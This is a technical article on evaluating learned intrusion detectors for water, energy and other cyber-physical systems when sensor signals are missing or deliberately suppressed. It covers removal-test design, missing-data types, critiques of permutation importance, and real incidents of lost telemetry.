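# Testing learned intrusion detectors in cyber-physical systems when input signals are suppressed or missing

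## What the detectors read and how their data go missing

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and control, such as a water plant or a power grid. A learned intrusion detector is a model fitted to data from such a system so that it can label or score current activity as normal or as an attack. Each detector needs a fixed set of inputs, so a model fitted to 51 sensor and actuator readings needs 51 numbers every time it runs. In a working plant, some of them will sometimes be missing, for example because a sensor has failed or an intruder has cut a connection. Researchers can test how much this matters by deliberately removing inputs and measuring how detection changes, which is called an ablation. Planning or judging an ablation requires knowing where the inputs come from.

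### One reading's route through a water plant

In a tank at a treatment plant, for example, a sensor above the water measures its level by timing the echo of a sound pulse off the surface, and outputs the result as an electrical current. An input card converts the current into a number for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that controls nearby pumps and valves. The PLC uses the number, for instance to start the inlet pump when the tank runs low, and also sends it over the plant network to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) server, where operators monitor the whole plant. The server then sends it to the historian, a database of time-stamped values. A detector may take its data from the historian, the server or directly from the network.

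The reading can be lost at any of these stops, and the loss does not always leave a blank. If the cable to the sensor breaks, the current falls to zero. Many plants use a scale on which 4 milliamps means an empty tank, so that zero current means a broken wire, but a badly configured controller will still report the zero as a level. When a PLC fails, every signal wired to it is lost at once, so the inlet flow and pump state disappear along with the level. A broken network link looks the same from the server, although the PLC is still running the pump.

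Some SCADA software holds the last value it received when updates stop, so the historian records a level that never changes. Historians also commonly save space by storing a value only when it changes. A steady tank level and a failed link then leave the same empty rows, unless someone has kept the quality flag sent with each reading. Finally, preparing the data for the detector puts all signals on a common clock, perhaps with one row every five seconds, and a message that arrives late leaves an empty cell in its row.

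Engineers call these measurements and status reports telemetry. A signal is one source of telemetry, such as the level sensor, and a feature is one number that the detector reads. Engineers often compute several features from one signal, such as the current level, its change over the last minute, and its average over the last hour. If the level sensor's data go missing, the detector loses all three features.

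### Packets or process values

*IPAL* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 industrial intrusion detectors and sorted them by what they read. Communication-based detectors read network packets. Some check the timing of messages, some check their order, and others classify each packet as benign or anomalous from a set of features. Process state-aware detectors read only the physical state of the plant, meaning the values of all sensors and actuators at each moment.

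When a level report that should come every second does not arrive, a detector that checks timing can treat the absence as an observation and possibly raise an alarm. A detector that reads process values instead has a missing value in its input, and someone must have decided in advance how the software handles it. One blocked link can remove both the packet and the value inside it, because process values usually reach the detector over the network. Wolsing and colleagues point out that the process data in the best-known water benchmark came from network traffic.

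Some detectors combine several kinds of signals. All signals of one kind form a view, such as the network view or the physical view. ProvICS, a dataset from a test rig with a simulated chemical reactor, has four views: activity logs from the supervisory computer, activity logs from the controller, decoded messages in the industrial protocol Modbus, and 22 physical variables recorded once a second.

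### Learning from attacks or from normal operation

The survey also recorded how each detector learned. A classifier trains on labelled examples of attacks and normal operation, and returns a class or a probability. An anomaly detector trains on normal operation alone and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. Plant operators have good reason to prefer anomaly detection, because a single plant has almost no labelled attacks of its own. Examples from elsewhere help little, since attackers tend to tailor attacks on industrial processes to one target.

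Most learned anomaly detectors measure departure from normal as an error. One common design predicts the next reading from recent ones and compares the prediction with what arrives. Another squeezes the current readings through a narrow bottleneck, rebuilds them on the other side and compares the copy with the original; engineers call such a model an autoencoder. Either way the score is typically an average of squared differences over the d values in play:

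s = (1/d) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the received value and x̂ᵢ is the model's estimate of it. The detector raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ.

In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) used a typical autoencoder on water data. It takes a window of ten consecutive rows, five seconds apart, reduces them to 24 numbers and rebuilds them. They set τ at the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction error on clean data held back from training, so one clean window in 200 sets off an alarm. With a new window every five seconds, that is about 86 false alarms a day, though many would be adjacent and look to an operator like a single event.

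The bottleneck also lets a missing input affect other channels. Every reading passes through the same 24 numbers, so a wrong value in the level channel shifts those numbers and changes the rebuilt flows and pump states, even if those readings arrived intact. This can raise the error in channels that have no fault, or mask the error that an attack would have caused.

### Scores and benchmarks

Five measures recur in this literature. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that coincide with a real attack. Recall (R) is the share of attacks, or of attack time, that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of normal time that the detector flags. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random moment of attack higher than a random moment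 of normal operation. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

A score computed over a whole recording can hide a detector's failure on particular attacks. Nijsse and colleagues tested what happens when dishonest participants corrupt a shared detector's training data so that it learns to treat certain attacks as normal. With the standard way of combining the participants' updates, recall on the targeted attacks fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, but F1 over the whole recording did not fall. Normal operation made up 88% of that recording, and the targeted attacks were a small part of the rest. Such a score could also hide the effect of removing a sensor that matters for only one or two attacks.

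Much of the data comes from two test plants. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down purification plant that treats five gallons a minute in six stages and has 51 recorded sensors and actuators. Its December 2015 release covers seven attack-free days and four days with 36 attacks. WADI (Water Distribution) models the network that carries water to consumers, with booster pumps and elevated reservoirs, and has 127 channels. Its October 2017 release covers 14 attack-free days and two days with 15 attack scenarios. There are so few attacks that if removing a sensor makes a detector miss one more WADI scenario, its per-scenario recall drops by almost seven percentage points.

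### Three ways for a value to be missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Let X be the full table of readings, including those that never arrived, and let M be the availability mask, a table of the same size with a one for each value present and a zero for each value missing. Split X into X_obs, the readings that arrived, and X_mis, those that did not.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the mask M is independent of the readings X, so that P(M | X) = P(M). For example, a radio link to a remote tank might lose one message in a hundred to interference, regardless of the readings.

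Data are missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, when the loss depends only on values that arrived: P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). Suppose electrical noise from a pump motor spoils the level reading whenever the pump runs, and the plant records the pump's state without gaps. Level readings then go missing more often at some times than others, but the pump's recorded state explains the difference.

Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when their loss depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for the data that did arrive. For example, an ultrasonic level sensor cannot measure a surface too close to its face, so its reading may vanish just as the tank is about to overflow. In that case, the missing level is itself the cause of the gap. An intruder who blocks the level signal to overfill the tank unobserved produces the same pattern.

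Telling whether a gap is MAR or MNAR requires knowledge of the instruments, because the recorded data lack the very values needed to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for testing because the easiest experiment, deleting values with a random-number generator, imitates only MCAR.

### Gaps in the recorded data

The public datasets are already incomplete as released. Four of WADI's alarm channels show no variation, so Nijsse and colleagues dropped them, which leaves 123 of the advertised 127. They filled WADI's short communication dropouts by linear interpolation, which a live detector could not do until readings resumed. They also excluded SWaT's chemical analysers, whose baselines had drifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. Two groups that report results on SWaT may therefore have given their detectors different inputs.

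Other data are missing because no meter was installed to record them, so a removal test starts from a plant that already lacks some measurements. This can limit detectors that check fixed physical rules, for example that a tank's level must change in line with the flows in and out. An audit by Cho and colleagues, cited by Nijsse and colleagues, found that rules of this kind, mined from SWaT's own data, flagged only 13 to 16 of its 36 attacks. The rules missed attacks on stages without meters and attacks that stayed within normal operating noise.

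The gaps are larger in ProvICS. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) lists the availability of each view: 98.7% for the physical process, 94.9% for the supervisory computer's logs, 94.9% for the Modbus messages and 77.6% for the controller's logs. The least available view comes from the controller, the device that operates the equipment. Incomplete input is normal for a detector that needs all four views at once, because the full set is present at most 77.6% of the time and perhaps only 66%, depending on how far the gaps overlap.

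The 3W dataset collects rare undesirable events in oil wells, such as blocked lines and valves that close when they should not. These events are faults and operating problems, not attacks. According to *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (2025), 65.90% of the dataset's 62,384 variables, counted across all recordings, are missing, and another 9.77% are frozen at one value. Some variables are probably missing because the well never had the instruments to measure them.

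Much of the rest seems to go missing at telling moments. In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) gave a large language model summary statistics from four pressure and temperature sensors and asked it to flag and name types of event that they had withheld from its reference material. It flagged 548 of 611 segments (89.7%) as new. For four of the seven withheld types, however, the names and descriptions repeatedly mentioned lost telemetry from the gauges at the bottom of the well. One type, a sudden restriction at the production choke, ended up with the name "Downhole Telemetry Loss with Dual Pressure Surge".

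Lopes and colleagues traced this to the data: many anomalies begin just as the downhole gauges go blank or drop to zero, because the gauges fail during the event. They concede that their detection rate therefore reflects recognition of both physical trouble and interrupted telemetry, and they leave a re-run on wells with unbroken telemetry to future work. They do not report how many onsets coincide with a gap, so the size of the effect is unknown. Because a gap in these wells is evidence of an anomaly, a detector that reads the gap may do well without learning much about pressure or temperature. Such a detector would presumably raise false alarms when a gauge failed in a healthy well, and might miss an event during which the gauge kept working.

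### Faults and suppression

Suppression means that an attacker removes or blocks signals, whereas in falsification the data keep arriving but are wrong. In one recorded SWaT attack, for instance, the reported level of a tank fell by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. A detector can catch a false reading like that by comparing signals, but suppression leaves it with one fewer signal to compare.

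MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of what intruders do to industrial control systems. Its entry *Denial of View* (2020) covers temporary failures, in which reports stop reaching the operators and the display recovers once the interference ends, so the test data resume after a gap. *Loss of View* (2020) covers lasting failures, in which somebody has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand, so the gap may well run to the last row of the test data.

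Both entries concern what operators can see, and in both the process may keep running regardless. A newer entry, MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026), concerns the reporting messages themselves. In the selective cases it describes, a gateway or firewall drops reports from field devices but lets commands through. An intruder can then still move the valves while operators receive no new reports.

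A blocked reading and a broken sensor give the detector the same missing value, so telling them apart takes information from elsewhere. One sign MITRE suggests looking for is a device that still answers when the control system polls it directly, which a dead device would not do, but has stopped sending its usual reports with no device alarm and no maintenance under way. MITRE also advises suppressing the alert when the change fully matches approved maintenance, so the monitoring software needs the maintenance calendar as well as the telemetry. MITRE states that there is no standard method for detecting denial of view or loss of view themselves.

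Faults can cluster around trouble, as the oil wells show, so they aren't always random. Deliberate suppression differs because an attacker can choose which signal to suppress and when, with the detector in mind.

### Telemetry lost during real attacks

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, describes how the farms' telemetry normally reaches the distribution company. Each farm connects to the grid at a substation that usually has no staff on site. A controller called a remote terminal unit (RTU) supervises the substation and exchanges data with the distribution company's SCADA system over a serial link, often through a cellular router.

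The intruders broke that chain at several points. They loaded corrupted firmware onto RTUs of one make, which made them reboot endlessly, and wiped RTUs of another. They also reset the serial device servers, which connect serial equipment to the network, and gave them unreachable addresses. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity and the grid stayed stable. CERT Polska classed the result as both loss of view and loss of control. A detector at a distribution company would have lost each farm's data as a block, which is very different from losing scattered values.

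Similar incidents at US water utilities in the summer of 2026 had worse physical effects. Intruders changed the addresses and passwords of PLCs that were reachable from the internet, and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The utilities could no longer monitor the connected equipment, which in some cases stopped functioning, and the reported consequences included flooding and loss of pressure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), though the number that lost telemetry may be smaller.

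People can easily mistake suppression for a fault, as happened at a Polish heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. Intruders attacked it on the same December morning as the wind farms. They stopped its controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the treatment of process water, and they made seven serial device servers and three network switches unreachable. Contractors were doing maintenance at the site, and according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the plant at first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by the contractor's engineers and reported it for information only. Its staff began recovery work at about 7:30, but the intruders remained active in the network until around 10:10. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day.

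## Deciding what the removal test should measure

When researchers report that removing a sensor barely changed detection, they may have run either of two experiments. They may have kept the trained detector and altered its inputs, or trained a new detector without the sensor. For the same sensor, one experiment can show total failure and the other no change, so anyone planning or judging a removal test has to decide which experiment the question calls for.

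### Same detector or new detector

Write f for the trained detector, x for its full input and y for the correct label. Let L be the average loss over a test set, a number that rises as the detector gets worse, such as the share of rows it labels wrongly. (For F1 or AUC, where higher is better, subtract the other way round.)

Test-time removal keeps f as it is. The tester takes signal j out of the test data, puts a fill value in its place because f still needs a number there, and runs f on the altered input x̃:

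Δ_test(j) = L(f(x̃), y) − L(f(x), y)

The difference is the detector's reliance on j. The alarm threshold stays where it was.

Retrained removal deletes j from the training data as well. The tester fits a new detector g to the remaining inputs x₋ⱼ by the same procedure and compares it with the old one:

Δ_retrain(j) = L(g(x₋ⱼ), y) − L(f(x), y)

This is how much j adds to the other signals, given that training procedure and dataset. There is no fill value to choose because g has no input for j. Normally, g also has its own threshold.

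Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call these two quantities model reliance and algorithm reliance. They point out that algorithm reliance doesn't measure how much either model relies on the signal, because it compares two models that share only the fitting algorithm. They usually express model reliance as the loss with the signal scrambled divided by the loss with it intact, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. This ratio is undefined for a detector that makes no errors on intact data, but the difference between the two losses can still be used.

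### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose two level sensors on one tank always agree. Their readings, a and b, measure departure from the usual level, so both are 0 in normal operation. The detector computes the score 0.5a + 0.5b and sounds an alarm when it exceeds 1. If an attack sets both readings to 1.5, the score is 1.5 and the alarm sounds.

If a broken cable sets a to zero, the score during the attack is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is under the threshold. The detector then misses every attack of this kind, even though sensor b still works and reads 1.5. A new detector trained on b alone puts all its weight on b, so the score returns to 1.5 and the detector catches all of these attacks. Both results are correct, because the first test measures how the existing detector performs without a, and the second measures how well a detector can perform when it is trained without a.

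The difference Δ_test − Δ_retrain is the damage that retraining would repair, which in the example is all of it. A large difference means that the remaining signals still contain the information but the current detector can't use it. If Δ_test and Δ_retrain are both large, the removed signal contains information that the others don't.

The reverse pattern, a small test-time loss with a large retrained loss, should make a tester suspicious. Training without j could in principle have produced a classifier equivalent to the old one with a constant in place of j, so the retrained classifier shouldn't do much worse than that. If it does, either the training went badly or the difference is noise. The argument is weaker for anomaly detectors, because they are trained to reproduce normal operation accurately, not to detect attacks.

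### Outages, purchases and claims about a model

Test-time removal is the relevant experiment for an outage, because when a sensor fails, the existing detector is still running with its existing threshold. Retraining takes time, and someone has to check the new detector before it goes live. If the sensor will be out for weeks, it is worth running both test-time removal, to estimate performance until the replacement detector is ready, and retrained removal, to estimate performance afterwards.

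When the test informs a decision on buying sensors, the detector should be retrained without the signal, because the plant will train its detector on the instruments it ends up with. One retrained comparison covers only one type of model, though. Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and finding the lowest and highest reliance on the signal among them. If even the highest reliance is small, the plant can drop the signal with little effect on detection, whichever of those models it uses later. If the lowest is large, all of those models depend heavily on the signal.

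With the two level sensors, this range is as wide as it can be. A detector that reads only a, a detector that reads only b and the averaging detector all catch every attack. Without a, the detector that reads only b still catches every attack, but the other two can no longer detect any. A reliance figure from any one of them would therefore be little evidence of whether the tank needs sensor a. The range is harder to work out for realistic detectors. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear and kernel-based models and left neural networks as an open problem.

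Retrained removal also undervalues backups. It assigns a value of zero to both a and b, but a plant that removed both for that reason would have no level reading. A backup is useful when the main sensor is out, and intact test data contain no such periods. A fairer test would train one detector with the backup and one without, then compare them while the main sensor is missing. The detector's design matters as much as the hardware. A detector that scores the larger of a and b keeps working if either sensor drops to zero. The averaging detector fails if either sensor does, so adding the second sensor makes it less reliable.

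Testing what a particular model has learned requires removing the signal from that model's input at test time, since g is a different model and may have learned something else. Even then, a fall in performance shows only that the output depends on the signal. The signal may be genuine evidence of an attack or a shortcut that happens to work in one dataset.

### Permutation and impossible inputs

Most of the standard removal methods come from research on explaining machine-learning models and were not designed for outages. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 such methods differ in only three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the effect. The behaviour might be a single prediction or the loss over a whole dataset. The summary might come from removing one feature at a time, which takes one run per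 feature, or from trying all 2ᵈ combinations of d features.

Two of the methods are closely related to the formulas above. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, shuffles one column of the data and reruns the same model. This is test-time removal with a fill value taken from a random moment. Leave-one-covariate-out deletes the column and trains a new model, so it is retrained removal. In the framework of Covert and colleagues, both methods measure the same behaviour (loss over the dataset) and summarise it the same way (one feature at a time), and differ only in how they remove the feature. Software packages may report either one as "feature importance".

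Permutation takes little compute and is popular, but statisticians have objected to it for years. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain what goes wrong when features are correlated. In data that record both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. In data from a water plant, shuffling the inlet flow would produce rows in which a tank fills quickly with no water coming in. The model was not trained on rows like these, so its output on them depends on how it extrapolates.

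Their simplest demonstration uses two features with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which influences the outcome. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points at a time. The training points lie along a diagonal band, but shuffling a feature scatters the test points over the whole square, including corners with no training data. In those corners, each tree predicts an average from one end of the band or the other. Shuffling the irrelevant feature therefore changes the predictions, so the feature appears to matter.

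In a larger simulation with ten features, a correlated pair had the same true influence as three independent features. Random forests and neural networks both ranked the pair higher, often above a feature whose true influence was 20% greater. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

One reply to the objection is to draw the replacement value from the values that are plausible given the other features, which statisticians call conditional permutation. Another is to retrain, either without the feature or with a shuffled copy of it. Hooker and Mentch found that these alternatives agree with one another about the order of the features, and that all of them lower the scores of correlated features. For a linear model fitted by least squares they derived the reason. With β as the feature's coefficient, the expected increases in squared error are roughly:

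permutation: 2β² · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

deleting and refitting: β² · Σδᵢ²

Here x̄ is the feature's mean, and δᵢ is the part of the reading xᵢ that a linear regression on the other features can't predict. The factor of 2 arises because the shuffled value has its own variance, which adds to that of the original reading. If the other sensors predict 95% of a level sensor's variance, deleting that sensor and refitting the model gives it 2.5% of the importance that permutation does.

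The sensors a and b show how far the methods can diverge. Take 1,000 rows of test data, of which 100 are attacks.

| What the tester does | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Leaves both sensors intact | 100 |
| Sets a to zero, same detector | 0 |
| Shuffles a across all rows, same detector | about 10 |
| Redraws a from values plausible given b, same detector | 100 |
| Deletes a and trains a new detector | 100 |
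| Shuffles a in the training data and trains a new detector | 100 |

Shuffling leaves about ten detections because one attack row in ten receives its value from another attack row. Conditional permutation leaves all detections unchanged because the only plausible value for a is b's reading. Like test-time removal, it keeps the detector fixed, but it produces the same result as retraining. Plant operators who used it to prepare for an outage would expect to lose no detections but would lose all of them.

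Recent work has moved further towards conditional methods. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trace errors to extrapolation and propose replacements that reduce or eliminate it, including a conditional version of model reliance. Cynthia Rudin co-authored both that paper and the one that defined model reliance by scrambling. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

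These arguments are persuasive when the aim is to learn which features carry information. They are much weaker for an outage test, because a real failure does produce impossible inputs. If a failed level sensor reads zero while a working one beside it reads 1.5, the detector still has to score that row, even though it is the kind Hooker and Mentch want to keep out of the calculation. Permutation still imitates a failure poorly, since a broken sensor doesn't transmit believable readings from other days. An outage test should feed the detector whatever values the plant's software would supply during the outage.

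### Removing and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) raises a similar concern about unfamiliar inputs. It evaluates methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a neural network. The usual check was to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy fell. But a network trained on whole photographs may fail on a blanked one simply because it differs from its training images.

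To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the network was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures and 0.5% of the time on altered ones. Networks trained from scratch on altered pictures reached 63.53%. Removing pixels therefore lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points without retraining and by 13 with it. Hooker and colleagues considered most of the 76-point drop an artefact, but 0.5% would be the relevant figure for an operator whose detector had just lost 90% of its inputs.

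The remove-and-retrain method blanks the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, trains a new network, and repeats the training five times to average out random variation. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Three widely used ranking methods did no better than picking pixels at random.

They also tried an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, but without retraining it began to fall early. This is because the formula for the data adds a common disturbance to all 16 features, and the fitted model uses the uninformative ones to cancel it. Similarly, a detector in a plant might use outdoor temperature to correct a pressure reading. Losing the temperature signal could then set off false alarms, even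 though it carries no information about attacks. That sensor would appear worthless in a removal test with retraining if the new detector could make the correction some other way.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not drop until all of a set of redundant inputs have been removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the method's scores, though this probably matters less for a list of sensor channels than for pictures.

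### Retrained removal on drone telemetry

In published ablations, the detector is often retrained without the removed features, even where the paper mentions only removing them. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for faults in drone flight logs. The detector reads 87 telemetry channels in 9.6-second windows and computes 18 descriptors of each channel, such as its mean, range and rate of change, for a total of 1,566 features. Boosted decision trees then score each window.

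They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is close to an average of precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score about 0.11 on their test data, where 10.6% of windows were anomalous. They then retrained the trees on reduced sets of descriptors:

| Descriptors available | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| All 18 per channel | 0.7516 |
| Without the dynamic descriptors | 0.7322 |
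| Without autocorrelation | 0.7432 |
| Moments only | 0.7484 |

The dynamic descriptors summarise change within the window, and autocorrelation measures how closely each sample resembles the one before. Across five training runs, the full detector's score had a standard deviation of 0.0043, so the drop of 0.0194 without the dynamic descriptors is probably real. The drop of 0.0032 for the moments-only version could easily be due to chance.

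That last row makes it hard to treat the drop of 0.0194 as the value of the dynamic descriptors. The moments-only version keeps only simple summary statistics, so it presumably lacks the dynamic descriptors too, yet it does better than the version that lacks only those. What a group of features adds depends on which others are present. Wei and colleagues also tried a broader set of descriptors, which scored 0.7448, slightly below the standard set.

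These results don't show how the detector would handle a sensor failure, because every version still received every channel and only the calculations applied to the channels differed. If a drone's barometer failed in flight, all the descriptors computed from its channels would become unreliable at once, in a model that had been trained with them. The anomalies are also faults rather than attacks, so the results support a choice of features for fault detection but don't extend to security without further tests.

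### The "Number" feature

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) reports a removal test with retraining that is easy to misread. The data were network traffic from 105 internet-connected devices, with 39 features per record. One feature, a packet count called Number, dominated the importance scores that XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, produces during training. Its median was 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. Such a clean split suggests the model may be using a shortcut, so Tolay deleted Number and retrained on the other 38 features to check whether detection depended on it.

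XGBoost's F1 barely changed without Number, falling from 0.985597 to 0.985574 on the main test set. If false alarms stayed constant, it missed roughly 130 more of the 2.9 million attack records. Tolay trained each version once, and XGBoost samples rows and columns at random as it trains, so a difference this small may be due to chance. A single decision tree improved in one respect without Number, as its false-positive rate fell from 0.97% to 0.82%.

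Tolay concludes that XGBoost's effectiveness "does not materially depend on Number alone". This is a fair claim about the training procedure, because other features separate the classes nearly as well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for complete separation. Number scores 0.94, the HTTPS feature scores 0.86, and a feature based on acknowledgement flags scores 0.81. When Number is absent during training, XGBoost builds its trees from features like these instead.

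The original 39-feature model can't do that in service, because its trees are already fixed. The high importance scores suggest that many of its useful splits test Number, and those splits would still test whatever value replaced it. If the software filled the gap with 0, every record would fall on the benign side of any split between 10 and 100, and the model might miss attacks. If the software used 100, the model might flag normal traffic. In either case, the other features might compensate for the bad value, or F1 could collapse, and testing a retrained model can't show which would happen. Tolay reports no test in which the original model lost the feature.

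Such a test would be easy to run, since it needs only the trained model and an altered copy of the test data. But it would simulate an unlikely failure. The Number feature comes from the same captured packets as the other features, so a capture fault would probably remove many of them at once.

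## Choosing which signals to remove

Most equipment failures, like capture faults, take out many features at once. A single sensor, controller or cable rarely corresponds to exactly one of the detector's input columns. A tester therefore first has to choose the unit of removal, meaning the inputs that disappear together, and a rule for picking which units to remove.

### What counts as one loss

The smallest unit to remove is a single feature, which is almost always too small for an outage test. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested models that predict the electric current in a fusion plasma. One of them, an XGBoost model, uses nine statistics for each measured signal over a 150-millisecond window: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, median, first value, last value, slope and share of zeros. Deleting only the slope would not simulate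 a real outage, because a dead sensor would affect the other eight statistics too.

One of Gupta's comparisons has this problem. When the end of the window was missing, error rose by 212% for an LSTM, a neural network that reads the window in time order, but by at most 37% for XGBoost. Gupta blanked the raw readings for the LSTM, but for XGBoost altered only the statistics most sensitive to the gap, such as the last value and the slope, and left the others as they were on intact data. Gupta calls the XGBoost figures conservative, and some of the difference between the two models may come from XGBoost's inputs being altered less.

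The next larger unit to remove is a sensor with all its features, followed by a controller with all its sensors. The SWaT test plant has 51 channels across six stages, and each stage has its own controller. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists 5, 11, 9, 9, 13 and 4 channels for stages one to six.

A test can also remove a larger unit, which may be a network segment, a region (such as everything behind one cellular router) or a whole view. Which unit to remove depends on what can fail or what an intruder can block. A test for the Polish distribution companies, for example, should remove whole wind or solar farms.

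The effect of a missing signal also depends on where it is lost. SWaT has a ring network between the field devices and the controllers, and a star network between the controllers and the SCADA system. A failed link in the star doesn't disturb the process, so deleting that controller's columns from a recording simulates it well. If a level sensor fails, the controller loses the reading too and may run a pump differently, which changes the rest of the data. A recording won't contain those changes, so the tester needs a simulator or a test plant.

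### Mapping devices to features

Column names alone won't reveal which features a device feeds. This procedure will:

1. For each feature, list every raw signal in its formula, including signals that only scale or clean it.
2. For each signal, list the equipment on its route to the detector: sensor, input card, controller, network links and server. Note any alternative route, since a ring network can usually survive one cut.
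3. For each piece of equipment, collect the signals that would have no route left without it, then every feature that uses at least one of them.
4. Simulate the failure by removing the raw signals and rerunning the feature code.
5. Check which features changed. If a feature changed unexpectedly, the map has missed a connection.

Suppose a SWaT detector uses 460 features. Of these, 459 are Gupta's nine statistics computed for each of the 51 channels, and the other compares the change in the raw-water tank's level with the flows in and out.

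| What fails | Channels lost | Features affected |
|---|---|---|
| Flow meter on the tank's outlet | 1 | 10 |
| Stage 1 controller | 5 | 46 |
| Stage 2 controller | 11 | 100 |
| Stage 5 controller | 13 | 117 |
| Centre of the star network | 51 | 460 |

The tank is in stage 1, but its outflow meter reports to the stage 2 controller. If that controller fails, the tank's balance becomes unreliable even though the level sensor and the inflow meter still work. A tester who grouped features by stage would miss this dependency.

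Features that mix several sensors can also make a dead meter look like an attack. Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection*, built Physics-GAT, a detector for water networks that checks whether readings obey physical laws. At each junction or tank i, it computes a mass-balance violation:

φᵢ = |inflow − outflow − demand| / (inflow + ε)

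Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second formula compares the pressure difference along each pipe with the loss expected from its flow. Each flow meter's reading is therefore used in the mass balances at both ends of its pipe and in the pressure check between them. If the meter fails and the software records zero, all three checks can show a violation. If the pipe is a junction's only supply, the denominator falls to ε and φᵢ becomes very large.

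Homaei and colleagues also tested the detector without the mass-balance feature, and F1 fell from 0.979 to 0.965. The comparison helps in deciding whether to compute the feature, but it doesn't simulate an outage, because no meter failure would remove the mass balance and leave all the flow readings intact.

Signals can fail together because they share equipment that doesn't appear on a network diagram. Gupta examined 300 plasma recordings and found that gaps in two instruments, an interferometer and a light sensor, were perfectly correlated because a single trigger starts both. When the trigger fires late, both signals are missing. The interferometer was also entirely absent from 23 recordings and the light sensor from seven, so they sometimes fail separately. A test should cover both joint and separate losses.

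### Four selection rules

A tester can pick units at random, by importance, by shared equipment or by searching for the most damaging set. These methods require very different numbers of runs, as this comparison for SWaT shows.

| Rule | What it estimates | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of three channels | Average loss from unrelated failures | As many draws as the tester wants |
| Three most important channels | Loss of the signals that matter most individually | 52 |
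| One controller at a time | Loss from a single equipment failure | 6 |
| Worst three channels, full search | Largest possible loss from three channels | 20,825 |
| Worst three channels, greedy search | A lower bound on that loss | 150 |

To rank channels by importance, the tester removes each one separately, sorts the results and then removes the top three together. A ranking from one model may not hold for another. Gupta describes plasma current as the most critical signal for every model, but for one of them, a convolutional network, removing plasma current raised the error by 27.7%, while removing the currents in the control coils raised it by 46.9%. Like retrained removal, ranking undervalues backups, because two sensors that can stand in for each other both end up near the bottom of the list.

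Grouping signals by shared equipment requires few test runs and gives results that a plant engineer can relate to an actual failure. It also suits security tests, because an intruder who takes over a controller or its link can block all its signals at once. However, the method depends on an accurate device map, and it doesn't cover an intruder who blocks selected signals from several controllers.

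### The worst loss and the cost of finding it

The worst-case loss for k signals is the largest increase in loss L that removing any k of them can cause:

W(k) = max over all sets S of k signals of [L(f(x̃_S), y) − L(f(x), y)]

Here x̃_S is the test data without the signals in S, and f is the same trained detector for every S. With 51 channels, there are 20,825 sets of three and 2,349,060 sets of five. If one run takes ten seconds, testing every set of three takes 2.4 days and testing every set of five takes about nine months. Retraining the detector for every set would be impractical.

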